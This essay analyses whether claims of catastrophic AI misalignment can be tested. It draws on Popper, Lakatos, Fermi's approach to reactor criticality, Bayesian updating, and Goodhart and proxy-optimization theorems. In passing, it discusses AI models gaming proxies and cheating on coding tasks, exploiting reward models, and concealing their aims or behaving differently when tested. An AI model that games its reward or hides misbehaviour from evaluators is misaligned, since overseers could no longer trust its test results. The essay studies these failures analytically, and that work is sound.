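| Good behaviour could never reassure anyone (Danaher) | Fails, because restraint in a wide policy space is evidence against the claim | Survives unless defenders can name reliable evidence from inside the system | Misses, because the warning does not depend on a record of behaviour |
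| The theory lacks successful advance predictions (Ngo) | Partly answered, because the claim says which precursors to look for | Survives | Survives in part, because designers still need to know which systems are optimizers |
| The theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems (Barnett and colleagues) | Fails | Survives | Mostly misses, because analysis of a design can refute the warning |
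| Nobody will build such a machine (Christiano) | Survives for systems that do not meet the preconditions | Survives in the same way | Survives, because a warning about an abandoned design has no use |

The readings are easy to confuse in an argument because a defender can answer each objection by switching to a reading that the objection doesn't address. Someone who cites a cheating coding model as a precursor is relying on the graded claim, and should be less confident in that claim if stronger models cheat less under similar pressure.

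## Can a prediction about a threshold be tested from below it?

Most of the critics' objections don't refute the threshold claim because it makes no predictions about the weak systems that researchers can examine. Philosophers of science have long argued about how serious a fault that is. Physicists faced a practical version of the problem in 1942, when they had to find the size at which the first nuclear reactor would sustain a chain reaction, ideally while it was still smaller than that.

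### What does falsifiability require?

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a clear criterion for separating scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. He proposed falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific theory rule out some observation that people could in principle make. An encyclopedia article, *Falsifiability*, explains that if a hypothesis H implies a checkable prediction O, and O turns out to be false, then H must be false too, because a true statement cannot imply a falsehood. If O turns out to be true, H has passed this test but may fail another.

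A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, even one that nobody can make yet. In 1900, a claim about mountains on the far side of the Moon was falsifiable, although nobody could check it until a Soviet probe photographed that side in 1959. The threshold claim can be falsifiable too if its defenders say where the threshold lies. For example, they could claim that any optimizer able to copy a strawberry cell by cell will pursue plans its makers would reject. A machine that could copy a strawberry this way but didn't pursue such plans would disprove the claim, although nobody has such a machine now.

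The claim fails the criterion if defenders say only that some such level exists. Popper pointed out that no observation can refute a bare statement of existence. Someone who says that white ravens exist can respond to every black raven by telling the searchers to keep looking. Likewise, a defender who never names a level can respond to every well-behaved system by saying the threshold is a little higher.

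Both of Yudkowsky's claims also describe what tends to happen, so one well-behaved optimizer would not contradict either. Popper faced this difficulty with statistical theories, since a fair coin can land heads fifty times in a row. He proposed that scientists decide in advance which very improbable results they will treat as refutations. That works for coins because probability theory gives the odds of fifty heads, but no comparable calculation gives the odds that a particular AI system will behave well if edge instantiation is true.

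### Why does no claim face a test alone?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis. To derive a prediction, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and everything else that might affect the result. The logic is then:

$$(H \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \ldots \text{ and } A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

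If O is false, at least one item on the left is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this point from physics to all of a person's beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem twice. Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. They kept the law and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit also rotated in a way that did not match the Newtonian calculation. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found one. This time the fault lay in Newton's law, and Einstein's theory of gravitation accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

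Suppose that AI researchers now test the graded claim, which says that failures grow with optimization. They take a series of increasingly capable models, measure how often each one games its proxy, and find no increase. The graded claim led them to expect one, but so did several auxiliary assumptions:

- The models search for high-scoring plans, as the claim requires, instead of imitating what people would do.
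- The tasks are rich enough to contain harmful shortcuts, and the better models can find them.
- The measure catches gaming when it happens.
- The developers did not train this particular kind of gaming away before the test.
- The models do not behave differently when researchers are watching.

A defender of the prediction can blame any of these assumptions, and may be right. Researchers can check most of them separately, for instance by planting a shortcut and confirming that the measure detects a model that uses it. The assumption about being watched is harder to check, because a model that hides its gaming during one test might also hide it during the check.

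Testing a prediction about a threshold on systems below it requires a further assumption that links the behavior of weak systems to that of strong ones. A result that seems to count against the prediction may therefore show only that this assumption is wrong. Optimists need the same kind of assumption to infer from ten years of harmless chatbots that a much stronger system will be harmless.

### When is it legitimate to save a theory?

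Le Verrier made the same move for both planets, so the move itself cannot be the problem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) suggested judging such moves by their results. He described science as a competition among research programmes. Each has a hard core of theories that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. An adjustment is progressive if it leads to new predictions and observers confirm some of them. A programme degenerates when its members absorb awkward results without predicting anything new.

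The proposal that an unseen planet lay beyond Uranus was progressive because it included a predicted position, and astronomers found the planet there. The proposal of a planet inside Mercury's orbit also included predictions, but they failed. If its defenders had then said that the planet was too small and dark for any telescope to detect, their programme would have been degenerating.

The same standard separates good and bad explanations for why a model fails to game its proxy. A defender of the prediction might say that the model didn't take a shortcut because it never found it. That implies the same model will take the shortcut once somebody points it out, which a laboratory can test quickly. A defender who says only that the model was not yet advanced enough, without saying how advanced a model would have to be, makes no prediction about any existing model.

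The threshold claim fares better under Lakatos's standard in one respect, because the threshold was not a later adjustment. But a programme must also keep producing predictions that come true, and a claim about only future machines cannot contribute any until those machines exist. Until then, its empirical record depends on the rest of the programme, above all on the graded claim. Lakatos set no deadline for producing successful predictions, and he allowed that a degenerating programme might recover.

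### How did physicists find a threshold before crossing it?

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release more neutrons. Some of these may split other nuclei, while the rest escape from the material or get absorbed without splitting anything. The reproduction factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. When $k$ is below 1, every chain eventually dies out. At $k = 1$ the reaction sustains itself, a condition physicists call criticality, and when $k$ is above 1 the number of neutrons grows from one generation to the next.

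A pile of uranium below criticality still multiplies neutrons. Uranium releases a few spontaneously, and each of these has on average $k$ successors in the next generation, $k^2$ in the one after, and so on. The total number for each original neutron is the multiplication, $M$:

$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \ldots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{for } k < 1$$

| $k$ | $M$ | $1/M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
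| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | No finite value | 0 |

The multiplication $M$ rises ever more steeply as $k$ increases, with no obvious last value before criticality. Its inverse, $1/M$, falls in a straight line, so readings at $k = 0.90$ and $0.95$ are enough to extend the line to zero at exactly $k = 1$. Operators therefore plot $1/M$, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains. They rarely know how many neutrons the source emits, so they divide an early neutron count by the current one. This changes the height of the line but not where it reaches zero.

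Enrico Fermi and his colleagues used a version of this method in a racquets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, many of which held lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so $k$ rose as the pile grew. Fermi (1952) explains in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the team took measurements throughout construction to avoid reaching criticality by accident and to locate the critical point "before actually reaching it".

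Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi plotted $R^2/A$, where $A$ is this activity and $R$ is the pile's effective radius. He used this rather than $1/A$ because $A$ would grow with $R^2$ even if an endless lattice of the same materials had a reproduction factor of exactly 1. In that case $R^2/A$ would have stayed constant, but it fell steadily. The table gives some of his readings and, for each, the layer at which a straight line through it and the reading above it would reach zero.

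| Layer | $A$ (counts per minute) | $R^2/A$ | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. A straight line through the earliest readings would have put it eight or nine layers too low. The estimates improved as the pile grew but stayed too low, so a builder who relied on them would have become careful too soon. But *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* notes that real plots of $1/M$ usually curve, and that some curve the other way, which makes the critical mass look larger than it is. One cause of the curvature is the position of the neutron source, because sources of equal strength can contribute differently to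 the multiplication.

The original design predicted the critical point much less accurately than the readings did. The team had first built thirty smaller piles, partly to estimate the critical size, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). The planned sphere had about 75 layers, according to an appendix to Fermi's report. If the team had followed that plan without taking readings or inserting neutron absorbers, the pile would have passed the critical point with nearly twenty layers still to lay. Fermi later concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated the reproduction factors by about 0.003 or 0.004.

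As a precaution, well before the pile reached its critical layer, the builders put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile and removed them once a day to take a reading. On 2 December the physicist George Weil withdrew the last control rod in stages. At each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, and Fermi correctly predicted where it would settle. In the afternoon he told a colleague, also correctly, that the count would keep climbing after the rod's next movement.

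### Why did the method work?

In a pile just below criticality, the count settles at some level, while just above criticality it grows until something stops it. Fermi could anticipate this change from below because the same process operates on both sides of the threshold. A neutron's chance of splitting a nucleus does not depend on whether the pile as a whole is critical, so a formula that holds only below $k = 1$ still shows where it will stop holding. A person who knew only that no pile had ever run away might have concluded that none ever would.

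This is a linking assumption, but it has unusually good support. Physicists had derived it from a process they understood, and they had measured the properties of the materials separately. They could also test the link before they reached the threshold, since each correct prediction of where the count would settle was evidence that they had the right law. And they approached the threshold in small steps. With all the cadmium removed, the finished pile had an effective reproduction factor of only about 1.0006. A team that doubled the size of the pile between readings could have passed the critical point even with the right law.

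Popper's later work distinguishes immutable laws from contingent trends (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). A trend continues only as long as the conditions behind it do, so extrapolating it is risky unless somebody knows those conditions. The falling values of $R^2/A$ were a trend, but Fermi had a law that explained why they fell and what would happen when they reached zero. Someone who plots the rate of cheating in successive AI models has a trend but no such law.

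The Chicago plot showed where the reaction would become self-sustaining, but not how fast it would then grow. With the rods out, the count in Fermi's pile doubled about once a minute, slowly enough for a person to control it by hand. Fermi attributed this to the small percentage of neutrons that emerge with a delay after a nucleus splits. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, growth above criticality would have been far faster, but the plot would have looked the same because it used only settled counts. The delay also made a pile just short of criticality slow to settle, but the settling time was a separate measurement. Similarly, we might learn little about how quickly an AI system's failures would unfold from evidence about where they become serious.

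### Which thresholds give no warning?

A four-digit combination lock is the opposite of Fermi's pile. It stays shut as firmly with three digits right as with none, so a person who pulls on the shackle after each correct digit learns nothing about how close the lock is to opening. No way of plotting the results would help, because they show no gradual change.

Yudkowsky's texts contain some thresholds with visible warning signs and some without. In most rounds of the heroin story, the programmers can watch the plans get worse. The penalty for side effects in MIRI's transcript fails all at once, when the machine learns about gravity.

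A threshold that gives no warning in behaviour may still be visible in the mechanism. A combination lock stays shut until every wheel is in position, but a locksmith who opens the case can see how many already are. An engineer who knows how the side-effect penalty works can foresee, without running the system, that it will fail once every action disturbs everything else. Analysing the design can therefore predict a failure of this sort even when past tests cannot, provided that the engineer can understand the design.

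A machine that conceals its aims is harder to test than the pile or the lock. Counting neutrons doesn't change how they scatter, but a machine that can recognize a test might produce its most reassuring readings when the danger is greatest. A plot of those readings would then suggest that the machine was moving away from the threshold.

### How much should an observation on weak systems change anyone's mind?

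Without a law like Fermi's, an experiment on weak systems can still shift the probabilities of the rival claims. The following example uses invented numbers. It supposes that one of three hypotheses about strong optimizers is true:

- The graded claim. Its probability before the experiment, or prior, is 0.4.
- The threshold claim. Its prior is 0.2.
- No systematic failure of this kind at any level. Its prior is 0.4.

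Researchers then measure whether proxy gaming rises with capability across a series of weak systems. If the graded claim is true, the probability of a rise is 0.8 rather than 1, because the measurement might be poor or the tasks too simple. The probability is 0.3 under each of the other hypotheses, because gaming might also rise for an unrelated reason, such as better models exploiting careless test design.

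Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities, or posteriors. If gaming rises, each prior is multiplied by the probability of a rise under that hypothesis, which gives 0.32, 0.06 and 0.12. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.50, makes them sum to 1. If gaming does not rise, the calculation uses the probabilities of no rise instead, which are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, and the total is again 0.50.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a rise | If gaming rises | If it does not |
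|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded claim | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Threshold claim | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| No systematic failure | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

A person who combines the two failure claims into one, "strong AI will go wrong", starts by giving it a probability of 0.60. A rise in gaming increases this to 0.76, and no rise lowers it to 0.44. The experiment therefore gives evidence about the general worry, even though it tested no strong system.

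But the experiment only tests the graded claim against the other two hypotheses. The threshold claim starts out half as probable as no systematic failure and stays that way whatever the researchers find. A rise in gaming even lowers the threshold claim's probability, from 0.20 to 0.12, because the graded claim explains the rise better. If gaming does not rise, the threshold claim's probability increases to 0.28, but only because the graded claim becomes less probable, and the hypothesis of no systematic failure gains in the same proportion.

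Models that cheat are evidence for the general worry, and the threshold claim is part of that worry, so a defender can sincerely believe that these models support the threshold claim too.

The equality of the two 0.3s matters more than their exact value. Suppose a defender says the threshold claim makes a rise somewhat more likely, with a probability of 0.4. A rise would then improve the claim's odds against no systematic failure from 1:2 to 2:3, but the defender must also accept that the absence of a rise would worsen them to 3:7. No probability lets one result improve the odds while the other leaves them unchanged.

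### Why can't a claim gain support without risking any?

The result is an instance of a theorem that Yudkowsky himself wrote about in 2007 under the name "conservation of expected evidence". For any hypothesis H and any possible observation E:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The present probability of a hypothesis must equal the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, a rise in gaming has a probability of 0.50, so the probability of the general worry averages $0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.44 = 0.60$, its starting value. If one outcome would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the other must lower it, so if no result on weak systems can count against a version of a claim, none can support it either.

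The theorem doesn't require the gain and the loss to be equal, so Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently give misbehaviour much more weight than good behaviour in a single test. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50, and a test has a 10% chance of showing dramatic misbehaviour if the hypothesis is true but only a 1% chance if it is false. Seeing the misbehaviour raises the probability to 0.91, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 0.48.

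These small losses add up, however, and if twenty such tests all find nothing, the probability of the hypothesis falls to about 0.13. That calculation assumes the tests are independent. Twenty tests of the same model, or of models that one company trained in the same way, provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests. Still, a person who counts every dramatic failure in full but ignores every uneventful test will become more confident in the hypothesis than the evidence justifies.

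These calculations also depend on auxiliary assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance that the gaming measure is worthless, in which case the probability of a rise is 0.3 under every hypothesis. Under the graded claim, the probability of a rise is then 0.55, halfway between 0.8 and 0.3. A rise would lift the probability of the graded claim from 0.40 to 0.55 instead of 0.64, and no rise would reduce it to 0.30 instead of 0.16. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, a defender can always blame the measure for an unfavorable result. But a defender who reasons with probabilities must apply the same doubt to favorable results.

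### Untestable now, untestable in principle, or false?

Critics sometimes move from "nothing observed today counts against this" to "this is not science" and then to "this is wrong", but these are separate charges. The claim about the far side of the Moon was untestable in 1900 and might have been true or false. A claim that is untestable in principle, such as the claim that white ravens exist, may also be true. Popper did not regard unfalsifiable ideas as worthless, and he thought some, such as ancient atomism, had later grown into testable science.

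If no available test bears on a claim, its probability depends on the other arguments for it, and may be high or low. For the threshold claim, those arguments concern mechanisms, such as whether future systems will search for the highest-scoring plan and whether a wider policy space would contain plans their makers would hate. Observations of weak systems, however many, cannot replace those arguments.

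Defenders can make the claim at least partly testable by committing to a range of capability levels where the threshold might lie. Suppose someone gives even odds that a threshold exists and, if it does, considers it equally likely to lie at any of ten successive levels. Each level that systems pass without serious failure rules out one possible location. After five levels, the probability that a threshold exists falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and after nine it is 0.09. This assumes that a system past the threshold would fail visibly, so the probability would fall less for systems that might conceal the failure.

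## What does the mathematics predict for weaker optimizers?

Fermi could locate the critical point from measurements below it because the same law governed the neutrons on both sides. Nobody has such a law for optimizers, but mathematicians and AI researchers have proved several results about how selecting harder on a proxy affects the thing people actually want. These results predict different outcomes because they rest on different assumptions, and weak systems would show a warning under only some of them.

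### Why would the best plan lie at an edge?

Behind the word "edge" is a theorem of linear programming, which deals with maximizing a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums. Lecture slides from Princeton use the example of a brewer who makes $A$ units of ale and $B$ units of beer, earning $13A + 23B$ dollars. The ingredients are limited:

$$\text{corn: } 5A+15B \le 480 \qquad \text{hops: } 4A+4B \le 160 \qquad \text{malt: } 35A+20B \le 1190$$

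The plans that the brewer can carry out form a five-sided region with these corners:

| Ale | Beer | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 34 | 0 | $442 |
| 26 | 14 | $660 |
| 12 | 28 | $800 |
| 0 | 32 | $736 |

All the plans that earn a given profit lie on one straight line. As the profit rises, the line slides across the region, and the last part of the region it touches is either a single corner or a whole side, which has a corner at each end. *LP Formulation and Geometry* uses this picture to explain the general theorem that if the score is linear and the allowed region is a bounded polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions), at least one of the best plans lies at a corner.

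The theorem depends on the score being linear. Soup improves with salt only up to a point, so the best amount lies well inside the limits. If more of everything always raises the score, the best plan must use up at least one resource. With diminishing returns, though, that plan can still be a balanced mixture from the middle of a side.

Arbital's general claim is much weaker than the theorem. Arbital claims that the best solution tends to lie at an extreme edge "on many classes of problems", but does not list the classes. A vertex also need not be weird. The brewer's best plan, 12 units of ale and 28 of beer, is ordinary and uses up the corn and the hops. An optimal vertex looks strange only if the score leaves out something people care about and the limits on it lie far beyond what they would accept.

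The brewery also shows that an error in a proxy can have no effect until it is large enough. Suppose the brewer writes down the wrong profit for ale. Any figure between about $7.67 and $23 leads to the same plan. Just above $23, the calculated best plan changes to 26 units of ale and 14 of beer, which lowers the brewer's real profit by $140.

The theorem holds for any system that finds the optimum, whatever its capability. A stronger system may have a larger region with more dimensions. A square has four corners, a cube has eight, and a 20-dimensional cube has more than a million. Arbital argues that patches for the extremes visible in a narrow policy space will therefore tend to miss those in a wider one. Counting corners supports the idea that new extremes appear but gives no reason to think they are harmful.

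### What changes when the policy space widens?

Arbital's condition for "more options, more problems" is about harm. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are the plans with the highest expected proxy score $U$ in the narrow policy space $\Pi_1$ and the wider $\Pi_2$, the condition on true value $V$, leaving aside whose estimates these are, is:

$$E[V \mid \pi_1^*] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad E[V \mid \pi_2^*] < 0$$

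In words, the best-scoring plan among the few is good, and the best-scoring plan among the many is bad.

This defines a kind of failure without showing that it will happen. Widening the space guarantees only that the best attainable $U$ will not fall, because every old plan is still available. True value can rise or fall with each new option. Suppose two machines each gain three options, one at a time, and switch to the new option every time. The true values of the first machine's plans are 5, 3, 1 and −2, and those of the second machine's plans are 5, 6, 7 and −100. Both machines meet the condition, but only the first has an early decline that could serve as a warning.

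If an optimizer picks the highest-scoring plan from a list in random order, and no two plans have the same score, the best plan is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. When the list becomes ten times longer, the old choice has a one in ten chance of still being the best. Otherwise, the old plan's good record is evidence about the new plan only to the extent that the two are similar.

### Does a growing gap mean growing harm?

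Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* begins with an auction in which several people bid on an item worth $10, and each estimates its value correctly on average. The winner has probably overestimated it. A system that estimates the value of its options and picks the highest estimate is prone to the same error, especially where its estimates are least reliable. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the system will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

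Yudkowsky calls this effect Goodhart's curse when it occurs in a system that optimizes a proxy. Searching for high values of $U$ also means searching for places where $U$ exceeds $V$. Arbital treats edge instantiation as a special case of the curse, and predicts that the curse gets worse as a more powerful system searches a larger space.

Suppose each option's proxy score is $U = V + X$, where the value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the option with the highest proxy score out of $n$. The table shows the averages.

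| Options | Proxy score of the choice | True value of the choice | Best true value on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

On average, true value is half the proxy score, because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and so contribute equally to any total. The gap between proxy score and true value grows from 1.09 to 2.29, as the curse implies, but true value also more than doubles.

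Bad choices also become rarer as $n$ grows. The chosen option is worth less than average with probability exactly $1/(n+1)$, which falls from 1 in 11 at $n = 10$ to 1 in 1,001 at $n = 1{,}000$. This is because an option with proxy score $u$ is exactly as likely to be worth less than average as a new option is to score above $u$, and a new option beats the best of $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. Someone with this proxy should search as hard as possible. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with a similar example and acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

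A widening gap between proxy and true value therefore does not show that harm is growing. To find that out, researchers have to measure whether true value falls.

Knowing about the curse doesn't always help a system choose better. In the normal example, halving every proxy score gives estimates of true value that are correct on average but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example with ten actions, discounting the unreliable estimates would help the system avoid the bad five. Arbital warns that a search over a very wide space will also find any large flaw in the discounts.

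The algebra alone doesn't determine whether a person loses or gains from the proxy's error. *The reverse Goodhart problem* considers alternative values $V' = 2U - V$, which exceed the proxy wherever $V$ falls short of it. In the normal example, a person with values $V'$ would get one and a half times the proxy's value. Some further fact about the proxy is needed to show that the error is a loss rather than a gain. One participant in the discussion suggests that a proxy chosen only because it matched a goal in past experience will almost certainly not be correlated with the goal near the optimum. That would explain why further search stops helping, but not why it would do damage.

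### What if a few errors are enormous?

The probability of a normally distributed error falls so fast with its size that very large errors almost never occur. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if $P(X > x)$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ increases. Formally, $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ must grow without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t > 0$.

In this invented example, true values are again standard normal, and the proxy measures them perfectly except for a glitch in one option in a thousand. Each glitch adds at least 1,000 points, and its size follows a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution), so differences in true value don't affect which glitched option scores highest.

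| Options | Chance that the choice is a glitch | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 0.00 |

True value rises, then falls to what the system would get by choosing at random. A tester who stopped at 100 options would see an improvement on average and a glitch in about one run in ten. Here the precursor is a rare, dramatic failure instead of a frequent, mild one.

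Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They accept every option whose proxy score is above a cutoff and then raise the cutoff indefinitely. The average true value returns to the overall average of $V$ under these conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them is almost always responsible.
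- The tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than that of $X$. For some $p > 1$, the ratio $t^p P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ increases.

They also prove an opposite result for light tails. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, and $V$ has a finite mean and no upper bound, then average true value grows without limit. Normal errors meet the condition on $X$.

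"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means that optimizing brings no lasting gain, because true value eventually falls back to average. Whether that is dangerous depends on what an average option does.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score well on a reward computed by a second model, which is trained on people's judgements. They usually penalize the KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues also show that if rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

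For example, the original model might produce some glitch once in a million outputs, and the trained model once in a hundred. The KL divergence is then about 0.08, compared with 1.40 for taking the best of ten outputs. If the glitch scores a million points, the average reward rises by about 10,000, while the average true value barely changes. The system has hardly optimized by this measure, so a low divergence would be poor evidence that it was still too weak to exploit its proxy. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

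Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on random text were harder to classify, and a search for adversarial inputs found no rewards large enough to matter. Both models are small by today's standards, and they warn that the errors in future reward models could be heavy-tailed. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail on a coding task, rules out heavy tails, but a solution that cheats could get the same score as an honest one.

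Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome if the error depends on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and all other options have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of value, but nearly all the very high scores come from middling options with large positive errors, so true value stops improving. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the middling options with $V$ near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. They suspect a similar dependence in experiments where true quality falls despite apparently light-tailed reward models.

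According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Cassidy Laidlaw proved in 2025 that the gap between proxy and true reward is bounded if the two have a minimum correlation under a reference policy and the system stays close enough to that policy. The theorem measures closeness by chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive to rare events than KL divergence is. In the one-in-a-million glitch example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

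The average error can grow by at most its original standard deviation times the square root of this divergence, or ten standard deviations in the example. This bound links a system that people have observed to one they have not. But it loosens as the new system differs more from the old one, so it is tighter for a slightly stronger system than for a vastly stronger one.

### When does optimizing a proxy do harm?

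True value can fall below its starting point if the attributes in the proxy compete with those left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that people care about and a robot whose proxy includes only $J$ of them. Its example is a content recommendation system. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure.

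True utility in the example is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that none can fall below zero. These starting values are invented, and the proxy is simply revenue plus engagement. As the system improves its proxy, both pairs change together:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
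|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system makes things better for about the first two-thirds of the proxy's rise. Utility then peaks at 20 and starts to fall, which would be visible to anyone measuring all four attributes but not to someone watching only the proxy, which keeps rising. The designers end up worse off than they started only during the last 1% or so of the rise, because by then the system is giving up a lot of diversity and well-being for tiny gains in revenue and engagement.

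Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm is certain under these conditions:

- Utility and the use of resources are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes.
- For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
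- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low minimum.
- The robot optimizes completely, so the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

For any utility level, however low, there is then a minimum for the omitted attribute low enough that utility ends at or below that level. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete proxy can be pushed to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

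The theorem describes the end of the process, so a weak optimizer could still be useful. It also assumes that engagement and diversity compete. If diversity took nothing away from engagement, or if the changes that raised engagement also raised diversity, raising engagement would not require reducing diversity. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a similarly limited 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues. The result shows that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible for the proxy to rise while the true reward falls, but not that this will happen.

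Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find conditions under which correcting the proxy works. They assume that the robot is efficient, so it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so improves the proxy. At regular intervals, people give it a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates and doesn't interfere with them, every step increases utility until the attributes that would go into the proxy no longer yield more than those left out. This resembles the middle rounds of Yudkowsky's heroin story, but the result is the opposite because people here know which attributes matter and change the proxy before the damage exceeds the gain.

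### How many patches does a longer list need?

A toy model can isolate the prediction about patches. A system has a list of options, 10% of them harmful, and picks the one with the highest score. If that option is harmful, the makers apply a patch that blocks it alone, and the system picks again until it picks an acceptable option. The number of patches equals the number of harmful options that score higher than the highest-scoring acceptable one.

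| Options | Harm unrelated to score | Harmful scores more spread out | Every harmful option outscores every acceptable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 5.7 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 29 | 1,000 |

These are averages. In the second column, harmful options are no more common at the top of the list than anywhere else, and a longer list needs hardly any extra patches. In the third column, all scores are normally distributed with the same mean, but harmful scores have twice the standard deviation, and the number of patches grows about fivefold for each tenfold increase in the list's length. In the last column, the number of patches grows in proportion to the list's length, as in the heroin story.

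A longer list of options therefore doesn't make patching hopeless unless harmful options are overrepresented among the highest scores. One of Arbital's preconditions is that whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours similar plans, which would put harmful options together near the top. Whether they outscore the best acceptable plan depends on the task.

The model also assumes that a patch blocks only one option. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its programmers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The post suggests that the robot should instead learn the general rule behind the patches, which is not to break vases.

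Suppose the 100 harmful options in a list of 1,000 belong to five clusters, and one patch blocks a whole cluster. Then the makers need five patches instead of 100, even in the last column. If a longer list adds only new colours of vase, five patches are still enough, and the prediction that patches will keep failing is wrong. If it adds new kinds of damage, the makers need more patches.

Partial generalization also helps a great deal. If each patch also has an even chance of blocking each remaining harmful option, independently of the rest, blocking 100 harmful options takes between six and seven patches on average, and blocking 1,000 takes about ten. Each tenfold increase in harmful options would add only three or four patches, so makers might reasonably believe they were nearly finished.

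How far a learned patch generalizes depends on which rule is simplest for the system to learn. In the discussion of the vase example, one participant argues that neural networks tend to learn smooth, simple rules before complicated ones, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people press a button to give a system its reward, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler rule that fits the training data than the one they intended. Another question in the post is whether a system could generalize from patches about vases, cats and paintings to a rule against imprisoning small children, and the answer doesn't follow from any of the theorems.

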